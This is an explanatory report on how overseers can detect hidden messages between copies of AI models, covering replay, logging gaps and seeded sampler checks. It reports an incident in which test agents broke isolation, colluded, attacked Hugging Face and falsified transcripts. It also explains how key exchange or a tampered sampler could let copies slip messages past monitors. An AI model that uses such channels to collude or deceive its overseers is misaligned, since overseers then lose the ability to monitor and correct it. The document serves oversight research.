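Stored memories are notes that the software keeps between sessions and inserts into later contexts. If the payer wrote "Harlow Freight uses dock 7" in March and replaced the note in April, the overseer needs the old wording to replay a message from March.

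When a context grows too long, the software may have a model summarise it and then continue from the summary. The overseer needs the summary to replay what the payer did afterward. It also needs the text the summary replaced, because the payer may have read and acted on a hidden message before the summary existed.

Records of timing matter less for a language model than for an ordinary program, because the model has no clock. A copy can respond to the time only if something in its context reflects it, such as a timestamp, an error message about a slow request, or the order in which two results arrived. The exact sequence of tokens includes all of these, but an overseer who has to reassemble that sequence from separate logs needs accurate times to put the parts in order.

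### Unrecorded, deleted and changed inputs

If the records omit an input, the overseer may not know it existed. For example, the payer's transcript might not show that its software inserted the day's exchange rates above every message. The overseer could then recover the rates only from another party that kept a copy, such as the bank that supplied them.

A company may also record an input and then delete it, or privacy rules may prevent the overseer from reading it. A deleted document often leaves a title or date behind, so the overseer knows it is missing and can estimate how hard its contents would be to guess. If the document still exists, someone with permission to read it could run the replay and report only the result.

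Deletion also limits where a replay can begin. *Availability Guarantee for Deterministic Replay Starting Points in Real-Time Systems* (2003) deals with systems that discard parts of their log while running, so a replay has to start from a point for which enough information survives. The payer's context accumulates, so losing a document from Monday affects a replay of Thursday if the document was still in the context then. If the software restarted the payer from a summary on Wednesday, the overseer can start the replay from that restart and doesn't need Monday's document.

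The most misleading gap occurs when the log contains a link to something that has since changed. The replay runs without an error, but it uses the current web page or contract instead of the original version. Saving a hash of the original, a short fingerprint computed from the file, would expose the error, because even a small change to the file almost always produces a different hash.

A hash can also help the overseer recover missing content, even when the hidden message is too short to show which candidate is right. If the log contains a hash of a missing six-digit reference number, an ordinary program can hash all million candidates and find the match, probably within seconds. This works only when there are few enough candidates to try them all. For the same reason, a company can't anonymize guessable personal data by storing only its hash.

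### One missing tool result

Suppose both copies look up a delivery in the carrier's tracking service and receive the answer "Delivered, dock code 4827". They shift each verdict by k, as in the earlier example with numbered wordings. Here k is 3, the remainder when 4827 is divided by 4. The reviewer has found a wrong amount on invoice 1182, so it writes "I have checked invoice 1182." The payer decodes this as "wrong amount" and holds the payment.

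The company's log has the message, the payer's action and both requests to the tracking service, but not the service's answer. By the time the overseer investigates, the carrier has moved the goods and the dock code is 5110.

| What the replay supplies | k | Verdict the duplicate recovers | Its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | None | None | Pays |
| A new answer from the service, code 5110 | 2 | Duplicate | Holds the payment |
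| The saved answer, code 4827 | 3 | Wrong amount | Holds the payment |

If the service doesn't answer during the replay, the duplicate treats all four wordings alike, and the overseer might conclude that the wording carries no hidden message. But the real payer held the payment, so the replay has failed to explain what happened. A new answer from the service is more misleading, because the duplicate then holds the payment, as the real payer did, and the overseer has no obvious reason to doubt the wrong verdict.

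The overseer can look for gaps in the records by checking how probable the payer's recorded actions are in the replay. If the duplicate holds a payment in only 2 percent of runs and the real payer held it, that could be chance. If this happens with three unrelated invoices, the probability is 0.02³, or eight in a million, and the replay is almost certainly missing an input or using the wrong weights. That isn't evidence of a hidden message, because the missing answer might have read "Returned to sender", which would be reason enough to hold the payment.

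The company can fix this by having its software log each tool's answer as it arrives, which takes about 30 bytes in this case. If the company didn't do so, the overseer may still find the answer in the reviewer's transcript, since both copies saw it, or in the carrier's records. A saved answer is enough to reproduce what the payer did. To test how the payer would have responded to other messages, the overseer would also want a snapshot of that morning's tracking data.

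### What investigators had after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were copies of two models. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a server for software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published at the same time, describes six days of work at OpenAI by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research.

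The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and 1.2 million server entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. To test how complete the transcripts were, METR drew 100 messages at random and searched for the step where an agent wrote each one. It found the step for 93 and a likely author for six more. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 percent of the messages, but that gaps within those transcripts reduced its coverage of the activity to a little over 90 percent.

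OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later estimated that they contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. The larger set came from a simpler search for any agent whose transcript mentioned the message board. An overseer who keeps only the records that look suspicious could likewise lose most of the context.

| What was missing | Why | How far the investigators could fill the gap |
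|---|---|---|
| The time of each action | OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available | METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, with a median error of about 12 seconds in tests but one error of about nine hours |
| Parts of many transcripts | Resets of the agents' computing environments, and transcripts that ended early | METR estimated that resets removed 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the board |
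| Messages on other services | The agents also used channels outside the part of the server that OpenAI copied | METR found traces in the transcripts and judged these messages a small minority |
| Messages from before July 6 | OpenAI replaced the server | METR saw only one earlier transcript |

METR reports that replacing the server erased the messages on the earlier board, while OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage. Both can be true if the new server started empty and the old messages survive elsewhere.

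A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, and one agent later found messages it had written but did not remember. An overseer trying to decode such messages can't run the sender in the context where it wrote them if the transcript no longer contains that context.

METR also found that agents had falsified the record of a command or its result in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases it found were small tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two are referring to different logs. According to METR, falsifying the record did not let agents see any output that the transcript lacked. A replay from such a transcript could therefore still give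 an agent what it had read, even where the transcript was wrong about what the computer had done.

METR could not replay the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access. Its researchers had much of the context but not the weights, the opposite of an overseer who holds the weights but has incomplete records. They had to work out what happened by reading transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors, and says that it could not rule out deliberate deception in the model's analysis.

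### Whether the agents wrote in plain language

The messages were mostly in English but became harder to read. OpenAI quotes an early one from May: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By July, the agents were putting abbreviated messages in directory names. One request for help ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that no other part of the program used the output of the bug the agent had to exploit, and that the agent was requesting suggestions.

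METR's researchers found such messages hard to understand without the surrounding context, but other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. METR's possible explanation is that copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, may share context without having to state it, which would fit the replay argument. The messages became much easier to classify once the researchers had nearly all the transcripts and could see what an agent had read before writing a message and what it did after reading one.

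Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. It classed 28 of the decoded files as a type that the encryption program OpenSSL produces. Reading such a file also requires the password or key, which an overseer might find in the transcript of the agent that made the file.

These messages were in an unauthorised place, which is different from having a disguised meaning. METR ran twelve systematic searches of the transcripts for behaviour such as communicating through other channels or deceiving people, but none looked for a second meaning in the messages. We therefore can't use the incident to estimate how often copies hide information in ordinary text.

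The Hugging Face incident shows how much an investigation can depend on another company's records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own incident, and had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's server. This gave OpenAI good evidence that both companies were investigating the same attack.

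### How long the records have to last

Some evidence becomes useful only long after the event. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed reasoning and actions from millions of past training and evaluation runs and found that agents had occasionally learned to use improvised channels during training. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident should also examine whether copies colluded and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

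Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 will require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

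Even then, the Act may not require the records an overseer needs for a replay. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but probably not checking suppliers' invoices. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A log that records a successful request to the tracking service but omits the answer might satisfy the law. Without that answer, the overseer could not decode the message about invoice 1182.

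Data protection law can conflict with keeping complete contexts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires, and it gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. A driver's name or remark on a delivery note may be personal data, and an unpredictable remark makes a strong key. A company that wants to keep complete contexts would need to justify how long it keeps them and restrict who can read them.

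AI providers may keep records for a much shorter time. According to its developer documentation in 2025, OpenAI kept the logs it used to detect abuse for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none of their content. Providers change these terms, so a company can't rely on them to keep its records. If a supplier's copy of the same model sends messages to the payer, the company would also need the supplier to agree to preserve that copy's context.

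## Private randomness and public-key methods

An overseer can record everything that two copies of a model read and still miss the random numbers they use. Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how two parties who share no secret can create one from private random numbers, even if someone else reads every message between them. Web browsers do this routinely when they open a secure connection. Two copies of a language model would find it harder, because a model has few places to keep a random number where the overseer can't find it.

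### Creating a secret in the open

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the best-known method in 1976. The two parties openly agree on a prime number, here 23, and a base, here 5. Whenever a result is 23 or more, they divide it by 23 and keep the remainder. 5² is 25, which leaves 2, and 5³ becomes 2 × 5 = 10. The table gives the remainder for every exponent up to 22, after which the sequence repeats.

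| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 17 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 22 |
| Exponent | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Remainder | 18 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 1 |

Suppose the reviewer picks the private exponent 6 and sends the payer the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. The payer picks 15 and sends back 19. The reviewer then raises 19 to the power 6, the payer raises 8 to the power 15, and both get 2, because

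19⁶ = (5¹⁵)⁶ = 5⁹⁰ = (5⁶)¹⁵ = 8¹⁵,

where the equals signs mean that the remainders are the same.

The overseer knows the method and has read 23, 5, 8 and 19. Multiplying the two messages doesn't produce the copies' number, because multiplication adds the exponents. Dividing 8 × 19 by 23 leaves 14, the same remainder as 5²¹, while the copies' number is the remainder of 5⁹⁰. The overseer needs one of the private exponents. With numbers this small, it can find 8 in the table and read off the exponent, 6.

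Real systems that use this method have primes of more than 600 digits, so nobody could write out the full table. Raising the base to a known exponent is still quick, since repeated squaring takes only a few thousand multiplications. But nobody knows an efficient general way for an ordinary computer to recover the exponent from the remainder.

Maurer's result that two parties with no hidden advantage can't create a perfectly secret key still holds. The messages 8 and 19 determine the shared number, so an overseer with unlimited computing power could calculate it. The number stays secret only while the overseer can't do that calculation. Under the same condition, the copies can also avoid Shannon's rule that a key needs at least as much entropy as the message. A pseudo-random generator could stretch one shared number into enough key for thousands of verdicts, and the overseer would again have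 the information it needs but not the computing power to use it.

### Hiding the exchange itself

If two copies working in an accounts department began sending each other 600-digit numbers, they would soon attract attention. *Public-Key Steganography*, by von Ahn and Hopper (2004), covers how parties who have never met or exchanged a secret can send hidden messages undetected. Earlier security proofs for steganography assumed that the sender and receiver already shared a key. Von Ahn and Hopper gave the first protocols that didn't need a shared key, and proved them secure under certain assumptions.

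One assumption is that the adversary has limited computing power. Without that limit, public-key steganography is impossible, because an adversary who could search every possibility could find the receiver's private number, as the overseer did with the table, and decode messages as the receiver does.

Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, identify two conditions necessary for secure steganography. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Raising 5 to a power modulo a large prime appears to be one, but nobody has proved that any exist. The second is that the sender can sample from the channel, meaning it can produce ordinary messages with their normal frequencies. A language model can do this for its own messages by writing them.

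The method in a later paper, *On Steganographic Chosen Covertext Security*, requires encrypted messages that look like random bits even to an adversary who can have other messages decrypted. The paper shows that such encryption is possible under the Decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Suppose somebody sees 8, 19 and a third number, which is either the shared 2 or a random number. The assumption is that with large, suitably chosen numbers, nobody can feasibly work out which it is.

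Under definitions of this kind, the adversary can't ask for the decryption of the message it is trying to read, since the answer would give the message away. But an overseer who can restart the payer from a saved state, with its private number intact, can ask it to decrypt that message without having to find the number.

*Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2026) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, an auditor can be unable to tell a covert conversation from an honest one even when the auditor knows the agents' models, protocol and private contexts.

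### Where a language model could keep a random number

That theorem and the replay argument are both correct. They reach different conclusions because they assume the overseer has different records. The theorem applies only when the agents use random numbers that the auditor doesn't have. In the replay argument, the overseer has the weights and the full context, and can therefore decode a message as well as the receiver can. That context contains everything a copy has written, including any random number it picked along the way.

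Suppose the payer picks 15 as its private exponent while it reasons. It can use the 15 later only because that token is in its context. An overseer who has saved every token, including reasoning that the software hides from users, can read the 15, raise the reviewer's 8 to that power and get 2. The overseer doesn't need the reviewer's exponent, so a full record of either copy is enough. This helps if the other copy belongs to a supplier that won't share its records.

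The payer can't avoid this by thinking of an exponent without writing it down. If its intermediate numbers already determine the exponent, a replay will rebuild those numbers and produce the same exponent. If they don't, the payer has no exponent until it samples one, and then the choice is a token. Rounding errors do leave tiny random differences in the stored intermediate numbers, but a copy would have to turn them into a reliable secret without writing anything down, which seems implausible.

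The table shows how the overseer's chances depend on its records.

| The overseer has | Can it find the shared number? |
|---|---|
| The method and the messages 8 and 19 | Only by working back to an exponent, which is infeasible with large numbers |
| Also the weights and everything the copies read, but not what they wrote privately | Only by guessing an exponent |
| Also every token that one copy wrote | Yes |
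| The weights, one copy's inputs, its seed and identical software | Yes, by regenerating that copy's tokens |

Guessing can work if the copies choose their exponents carelessly. When Ballestero and colleagues let models name any positive number, the fourth most common answer made up 5.8 percent of responses, so the top four together must have made up at least 23 percent. An overseer could run a duplicate of the reviewer many times, list the exponents it picks most often, and raise 5 to each one to see which gives 8. A match would confirm the guess, whereas a guess at a one-bit message can't be checked this way.

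Long numbers are much safer, even when a model picks the digits badly. If each digit of a 77-digit exponent carried only two bits of uncertainty, instead of the 3.3 bits of a truly random digit, the whole exponent would still carry 154 bits, far more than anyone can search.

A random number stays private only if it comes from somewhere outside the overseer's records, such as reasoning that the overseer doesn't save. The copy must also still have the number when the other copy's reply arrives. If the software deletes a copy's reasoning after every message, the copy loses the number unless it has stored it elsewhere. The danger is greatest when the software keeps the reasoning available to the copy but doesn't give it to the overseer.

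The number could also come from a tool. A copy that can run programs may be able to generate random numbers far better than by writing digits itself, and a program can keep a number in a file that never enters the copy's context. The overseer then needs the tool's output and files as well as a complete record of tokens. A copy would probably need tools for the arithmetic too, because even the most compact public-key methods in common use take millions of single-digit multiplications by hand, which would be slow and error-prone for a model working token by token. The programs a copy runs are therefore a good place for the overseer to look.

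The remaining possibility is the sampler, the program that uses the model's probabilities to choose tokens. A model can't control its own random draws, but somebody who has broken into the server might. That person could also replace the sampler with one that chooses tokens to encode a message, without changing the weights or the instructions.

### Checking tokens against a seed

An overseer who sets the seed and keeps it can check the sampler's output. The weights, the context and the seed normally determine one correct token at each position. In the refund example, a draw of 0.70 has to select escalation, so a server that returned "look up the order" would have made an error or chosen the token on some other basis.

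Many servers use a different procedure that gives the same probabilities. They use the seed to generate a random number for every candidate, add it to the candidate's score, and choose the candidate with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes each candidate's chance of being chosen exactly equal to its softmax probability. The table applies this procedure to the refund example with invented random numbers.

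| Candidate | Score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.50 | 0.20 | 2.70 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 1.60 | 2.95 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Deny the request | −1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Escalation's total is 0.25 higher than lookup's. If the server returned a lookup instead of an escalation, *DiFR* would give that token a score of 0.25, the gap between the correct token's total and the returned token's total. Small gaps are weak evidence of tampering because a rounding error can easily reverse a lead of 0.001, but larger gaps are harder to explain that way.

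The overseer feeds the recorded text through the model once, as it does when computing a message's likelihood, instead of generating the text again. It then checks each token separately, so an early mismatch doesn't affect the later checks. This is also faster than generating text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put the speedup at three to ten times.

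In *DiFR*'s tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched when the server and the verifier used the same seed. Where they differed, usually only two or three alternatives were plausible. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the correct model from one with its weights rounded to four bits, and it detected a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. An overseer can therefore use the same check to find out whether its weights and settings match the payer's, as every kind of replay requires.

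Without the seed, the overseer can only test whether the text looks typical of the model, for example by measuring how surprising the tokens are on average. *DiFR* defeated this test by adjusting the temperature of a rounded model until its average surprise matched the original's. The test then did little better than chance at telling the two models apart. The seeded check still worked, because very few of the many equally typical texts match a given seed.

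The smallest changes were hard to detect with this check when the server and the verifier used different hardware to run the larger Qwen model tested. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one propose several tokens at once. An overseer whose servers use it would need a modified check and probably extra records.

### How much a tampered sampler can send

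Rinberg and colleagues designed their system to protect a developer's weights from theft. They consider an intruder who controls the server that runs the model and tries to smuggle the weights out inside ordinary replies to users. The developer can't close this channel, because the server has to send replies.

In their design, a separate computer logs every request and reply, with the seed and the exact version of the model. An isolated verification server repeats the calculation for a random sample of replies, and a security team examines any large discrepancies. The intruder must not be able to predict which replies the server will check. If one reply in 100 contains stolen data, a random check of 460 replies has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does.

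The amount of information that can get past the check has a simple upper limit. Let Aₜ be the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position t, and |Aₜ| the number of tokens in it. An intruder who wants to avoid detection can choose only among these, so a reply can carry at most

log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + log₂|A₃| + … bits.

A position with one acceptable token can carry no hidden information, since log₂ 1 = 0, and a position with two can carry one bit. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding errors left the correct token uncertain at only about 2 percent of positions. If two tokens are acceptable at each of these, a message can carry at most 0.02 hidden bits per token on average. At that rate, a hidden two-bit verdict on an invoice would take about 100 tokens, far more than "My check of invoice 1182 is complete" contains. An intruder who could use any token from a vocabulary of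 100,000 could hide almost 17 bits at every position.

For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5 percent of the amount possible without it. A theft that took one day without the check would take more than 200 days with it. The reported false-alarm rate is less than 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the list of contributions.

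All of this depends on a trustworthy seed. An intruder who could influence the seed might send information without causing any mismatch. The overseer should therefore generate the seed on a separate system, tie it to the request, and limit and record any retries.

### Adding up evidence over many replies

Even an honest server produces mismatches, so the overseer has to decide how many to tolerate. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured the mismatches that occur without tampering in four models and tested a method for detecting tampering. The last column of the table covers an intruder who doesn't know the seed.

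| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest replies with a mismatch | Median replies before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 |

An alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless, because between 41 and 87 percent of honest replies contain at least one. The gap between the two leading candidates is more informative. Honest servers returned a different token 10 to 40 percent of the time where the two were nearly tied, but less than 0.1 percent of the time where the gap was widest.

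The method keeps a running score. Suppose that at most 10 percent of honest replies contain a mismatch with a wide gap. The score starts at 1, and the overseer multiplies it by 5.5 after each reply that contains such a mismatch and by 0.5 after each reply that doesn't. For an honest server at the 10 percent limit, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem from probability theory then guarantees that the chance of its ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the overseer keeps watching. If tampering causes wide-gap mismatches in half of all replies, the score typically passes 200 after about 11 replies.

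The actual method adjusts the multipliers as it goes and averages seven such scores for different gap sizes. It also allows for error in estimating the honest rate, which brings the guaranteed limit on false alarms to 1 percent. The guarantee holds only if the model, the software and the mix of requests have not changed since the overseer measured that rate.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 sequences of 250 replies, drawn repeatedly from a smaller set. The seeded check detected an intruder without the seed in every sequence and never raised a false alarm. The researchers also tried an alarm that went off at the first token labelled dangerous by Rinberg and colleagues' classifier. It missed this intruder every time and raised a false alarm on every honest sequence. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from different tokens, so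 the result counts against this particular use of their classifier.

It was harder to catch an intruder who knew the seed. For Qwen3-32B, the method detected every sequence in which such an intruder sent 0.026 bits per token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest mismatches more often have wide gaps, it detected none at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but sending a two-bit verdict would take only about 66. The seeded check is therefore much better at protecting a large file than at stopping short messages. The overseer should keep the seed from anyone who might tamper with the sampler, if it can.

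### Messages that pass the check

The seeded check compares the tokens with the model's own probabilities, so it can't detect a message that those probabilities already carry. In the earlier example, the weights make "My check of invoice 1182 is complete" eight times as likely when the amount is wrong as when the invoice is in order. An honest sampler draws from those probabilities and the verifier computes the same ones from the same context, so every token matches. Rinberg and colleagues note a similar exception for their system, which offers no defence if revealing the weights is part of the model's intended behaviour.

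A match still helps the overseer. If the reviewer's text passes the check, it depends only on the weights, the context and the seed, apart from the small leeway that rounding errors allow. Tampering with the sampler can't have added much to it, so any hidden verdict must come from the model, which is the case that replay can handle. The overseer can run the reviewer under each possible verdict or replay the payer. The saved tokens already include any random number that either copy picked for itself.

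After a mismatch, the overseer would do better to examine the server than the models. If the hidden message came from a tampered sampler, the reviewer's weights may contain no trace of the code, and a duplicate of the reviewer would never produce the message. The intended reader may also be someone outside the company with their own key, and then replaying the payer would reveal nothing either.

The check also covers only the text the model generates. If a copy runs a program that produces its own random numbers, the program can hold a secret that never appears in the copy's text, even if every token matches the seed. The overseer can extend the check to tools by supplying their random numbers from its own software and recording the seed. It would still need a full record of what any outside service returned to the copies.

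## Finding a message that cannot be decoded

An overseer who can't obtain the key may still be able to show that the reviewer's messages contain hidden information. To do this, the overseer needs to know how the reviewer would write without a hidden message, and can learn much of this from the weights.

### Comparing a text with ordinary text

Cachin (1998), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that a text is ordinary or that it carries a hidden message. Let C(x) be the probability of a text x in ordinary writing, and S(x) its probability when the sender is hiding messages. Cachin measured a code's security by the divergence between the two distributions,

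D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) × log₂(C(x)/S(x)).

The divergence between the two distributions limits how well any detector can tell them apart, whatever its computing power. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, in which case the code is perfectly secure.

Suppose the reviewer ends each message with either "complete" or "finished". From the weights and the exact prompt, the overseer calculates that the reviewer would ordinarily write "complete" 80 percent of the time and "finished" 20 percent. If the reviewer is using the two words to send hidden bits, and zeros and ones are equally common, each word will appear half the time. The divergence per message is

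0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits.

To test for the code, the overseer divides S by C for each message and multiplies the results. Each "complete" contributes a factor of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each "finished" a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If ten of 20 messages end in "finished", the product is about 87, so the messages are 87 times as likely with the code as without it. If only four do, as the overseer would expect from ordinary writing, the product is about 1/47.

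The table shows how often the overseer would be wrong if it suspected a code whenever the product exceeded 1.

| Messages | False alarms | Missed codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 26% | 19% |
| 20 | 9% | 6% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The lowest total of the two error rates that any test can achieve is 1 − TV, as *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) states. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. For one message, TV is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so the lowest total is 0.7.

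The overseer must also consider how common hidden messages are. If one exchange in a thousand contains them, a product of 87 raises the probability to only 8 percent. But if half of 50 messages end in "finished", the product is about 70,000 and the probability is nearly 99 percent. A small divergence per message therefore gives the copies little protection over a long exchange. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* raises a similar objection to a weaker security standard, under which the warden's probability of error can still tend to zero.

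If the reviewer ordinarily used both words equally often, every factor would be 1, and the overseer would learn nothing even from a million messages. But a key can hide the verdict perfectly without hiding that a code is in use. In the earlier example with a shared shift, the reviewer used all four wordings equally often, whatever the verdict. If it would ordinarily write "I have checked invoice 1182" 70 percent of the time and each of the other wordings 10 percent, those equal frequencies would be evidence of a code. The odds in favour of a code would grow by a factor of about 1.5 per message, or about a thousand after 16 messages, though the overseer still couldn't read any of the verdicts.

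### Which text counts as ordinary

If somebody has tampered with the sampler, the overseer can compute the ordinary distribution directly from the weights and the context. But if the reviewer itself chose the code, the test fails, as the seeded check does, because the model's own probabilities already reflect the code.

The overseer then needs another source of ordinary text. It could run the duplicate without giving it a verdict to report, or use a version of the model from before some suspect training, but either change might affect word choice for reasons unrelated to hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues consider the problem circular for a model's written reasoning, because collecting examples without hidden content requires already being able to recognise them.

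An unknown prompt weakens the test in a different way. Suppose the records omit an instruction that was equally likely to be one of two. Under the first, the reviewer ordinarily writes "finished" 20 percent of the time, and under the second 50 percent. The ordinary probability of the whole series of messages is now an average,

C(x) = ½ × C₁(x) + ½ × C₂(x),

where C₁ and C₂ are its probabilities under the two instructions. If ten of 20 messages end in "finished", the evidence for a code falls from 87 to 1 to about 2 to 1. More messages can never raise it above 2 to 1, because the second instruction explains the text as well as a code does. An overseer who simply assumed the first instruction could accuse an honest reviewer. Other parts of the text may show which instruction the reviewer had, so the overseer should use them before it compares the endings.

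### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues don't need a sample of ordinary text because they measure the steganographic gap, which compares how much a text helps the receiver with how much it helps an outside reader who doesn't know the code.

To measure this help, they define generalised V-information, which is the improvement in the best score a particular kind of reader can get on a task once it has the text. Let Y be the correct answer, X what the reader knows without the text, and Z the text. The function u gives the score for an answer, and V is the set of methods the reader is able to use. Without the text, the best average score is

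U(Y | X) = max over d in V of the average of u(Y, d(X)),

where d(X) is the answer that method d gives. With the text, d can use Z as well, and the generalised V-information is

I(Z → Y | X) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

Usable information can't be negative, because the definition lets a reader ignore the text. Unlike Shannon's measure, it depends on the reader's abilities, so a letter in French has none for somebody who knows no French.

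Dividing the difference between the two readers' gains by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

normalised gap = (I_receiver − I_outside) / I_receiver.

Suppose the payer and an outside reader each try to name the reviewer's verdict, and each is right 25 percent of the time without the message. With it, the payer is right 85 percent of the time and the outside reader 40 percent. Their gains are 60 and 15 points, so the gap is 45 points. Dividing that by the payer's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means that three quarters of the message's usefulness is available only to the payer.

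Cachin's problem is a special case where the task is to tell whether a text contains a hidden message. If the receiver always knows the answer and only statistics limit the outside reader, the normalised gap equals 1 − TV. In the two-word example, the gap is 0.7 for one message and about 0.14 for 20. With a different task, the gap can reveal even a code with zero divergence, because the hidden verdicts still improve the payer's decisions.

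### Experiments with the gap

Anwar and colleagues first simulated a code. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights received its own reasoning in plain English, while an identical model received the same reasoning with some words encoded in ROT-13. As the share of encoded words rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

The researchers got that result only after writing out all the numbers as words. When they kept the numerals, the gap on two sets of mainly mathematical questions never exceeded 0.15, because the second model could work out the answer from the numerals. On the same texts, the gap rose sharply when the task was to say whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated, which depends on the words. An overseer who tests only one task can therefore miss a message that would matter for another.

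They also trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a substitution cipher, using 2,000 to 6,000 examples, and asked various models to recover a secret from its reasoning. The gap grew with more training. It was smaller for outside readers based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, perhaps because related models interpret text similarly or because the newer models have stricter safeguards.

Some codes produce no gap. In a loan task like the one Karpov discussed, a model learned to write negative summaries of applicants it would reject. The trained model and the original both predicted the decision correctly about 88 percent of the time from these summaries, and the original gained more from them. Anwar and colleagues don't classify the tone as steganography because any capable model can interpret it.

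### Whether the readers differ only in the key

A gap points to a hidden code only if the two readers would otherwise benefit equally from the text. Anwar and colleagues call this assumption matched public capability. They give an example with no hidden message, in which a number is a noisy clue to a yes-or-no answer. A reader who uses the number well is right 69 percent of the time, while one who always answers yes is right 50 percent of the time, a gap of 19 points.

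Differences in style can have the same effect. In a later loan experiment, the outside reader had learned from short, bulleted summaries and was right only 48 percent of the time on longer summaries with a code in their headings. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65 percent, close to the 70 percent possible from the financial facts alone. The unfamiliar style had caused about a third of the original 52-point gap.

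A weaker outside reader can also make the gap too small. At low levels of ROT-13, a Qwen model with three billion weights gained more from the reasoning than the larger model did, because the smaller model had done worse without the reasoning. This made the gap negative.

If the code is in the weights, a duplicate of the payer can't serve as the outside reader, because it has the code too. In the coin experiment described earlier, the gap was about zero whenever the two readers were identical, even for text that a normally trained model could hardly use. The overseer would need a reader with different weights, such as the version from before the suspect training. Unlike a duplicate, that reader might differ from the payer in ability, so the overseer would also have to check that any gap didn't come from such a difference.

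If the key is a document that the overseer lacks, a duplicate without that document is a much better choice. But the overseer can't measure the payer's gain by replay, because it can't reproduce the payer's context. It would have to withhold some messages from the real payer during normal operation and see how well the payer's decisions turn out without them.

The document that the duplicate lacks may also make a message's open content more useful to the payer. If only the payer has the ledger, only the payer can use the words "invoice 1182" to look up an entry, so the message would help it more even without a code. The overseer can separate the two explanations by substituting one of the other wordings, as in the replay tests, since this changes any code but keeps the invoice number.

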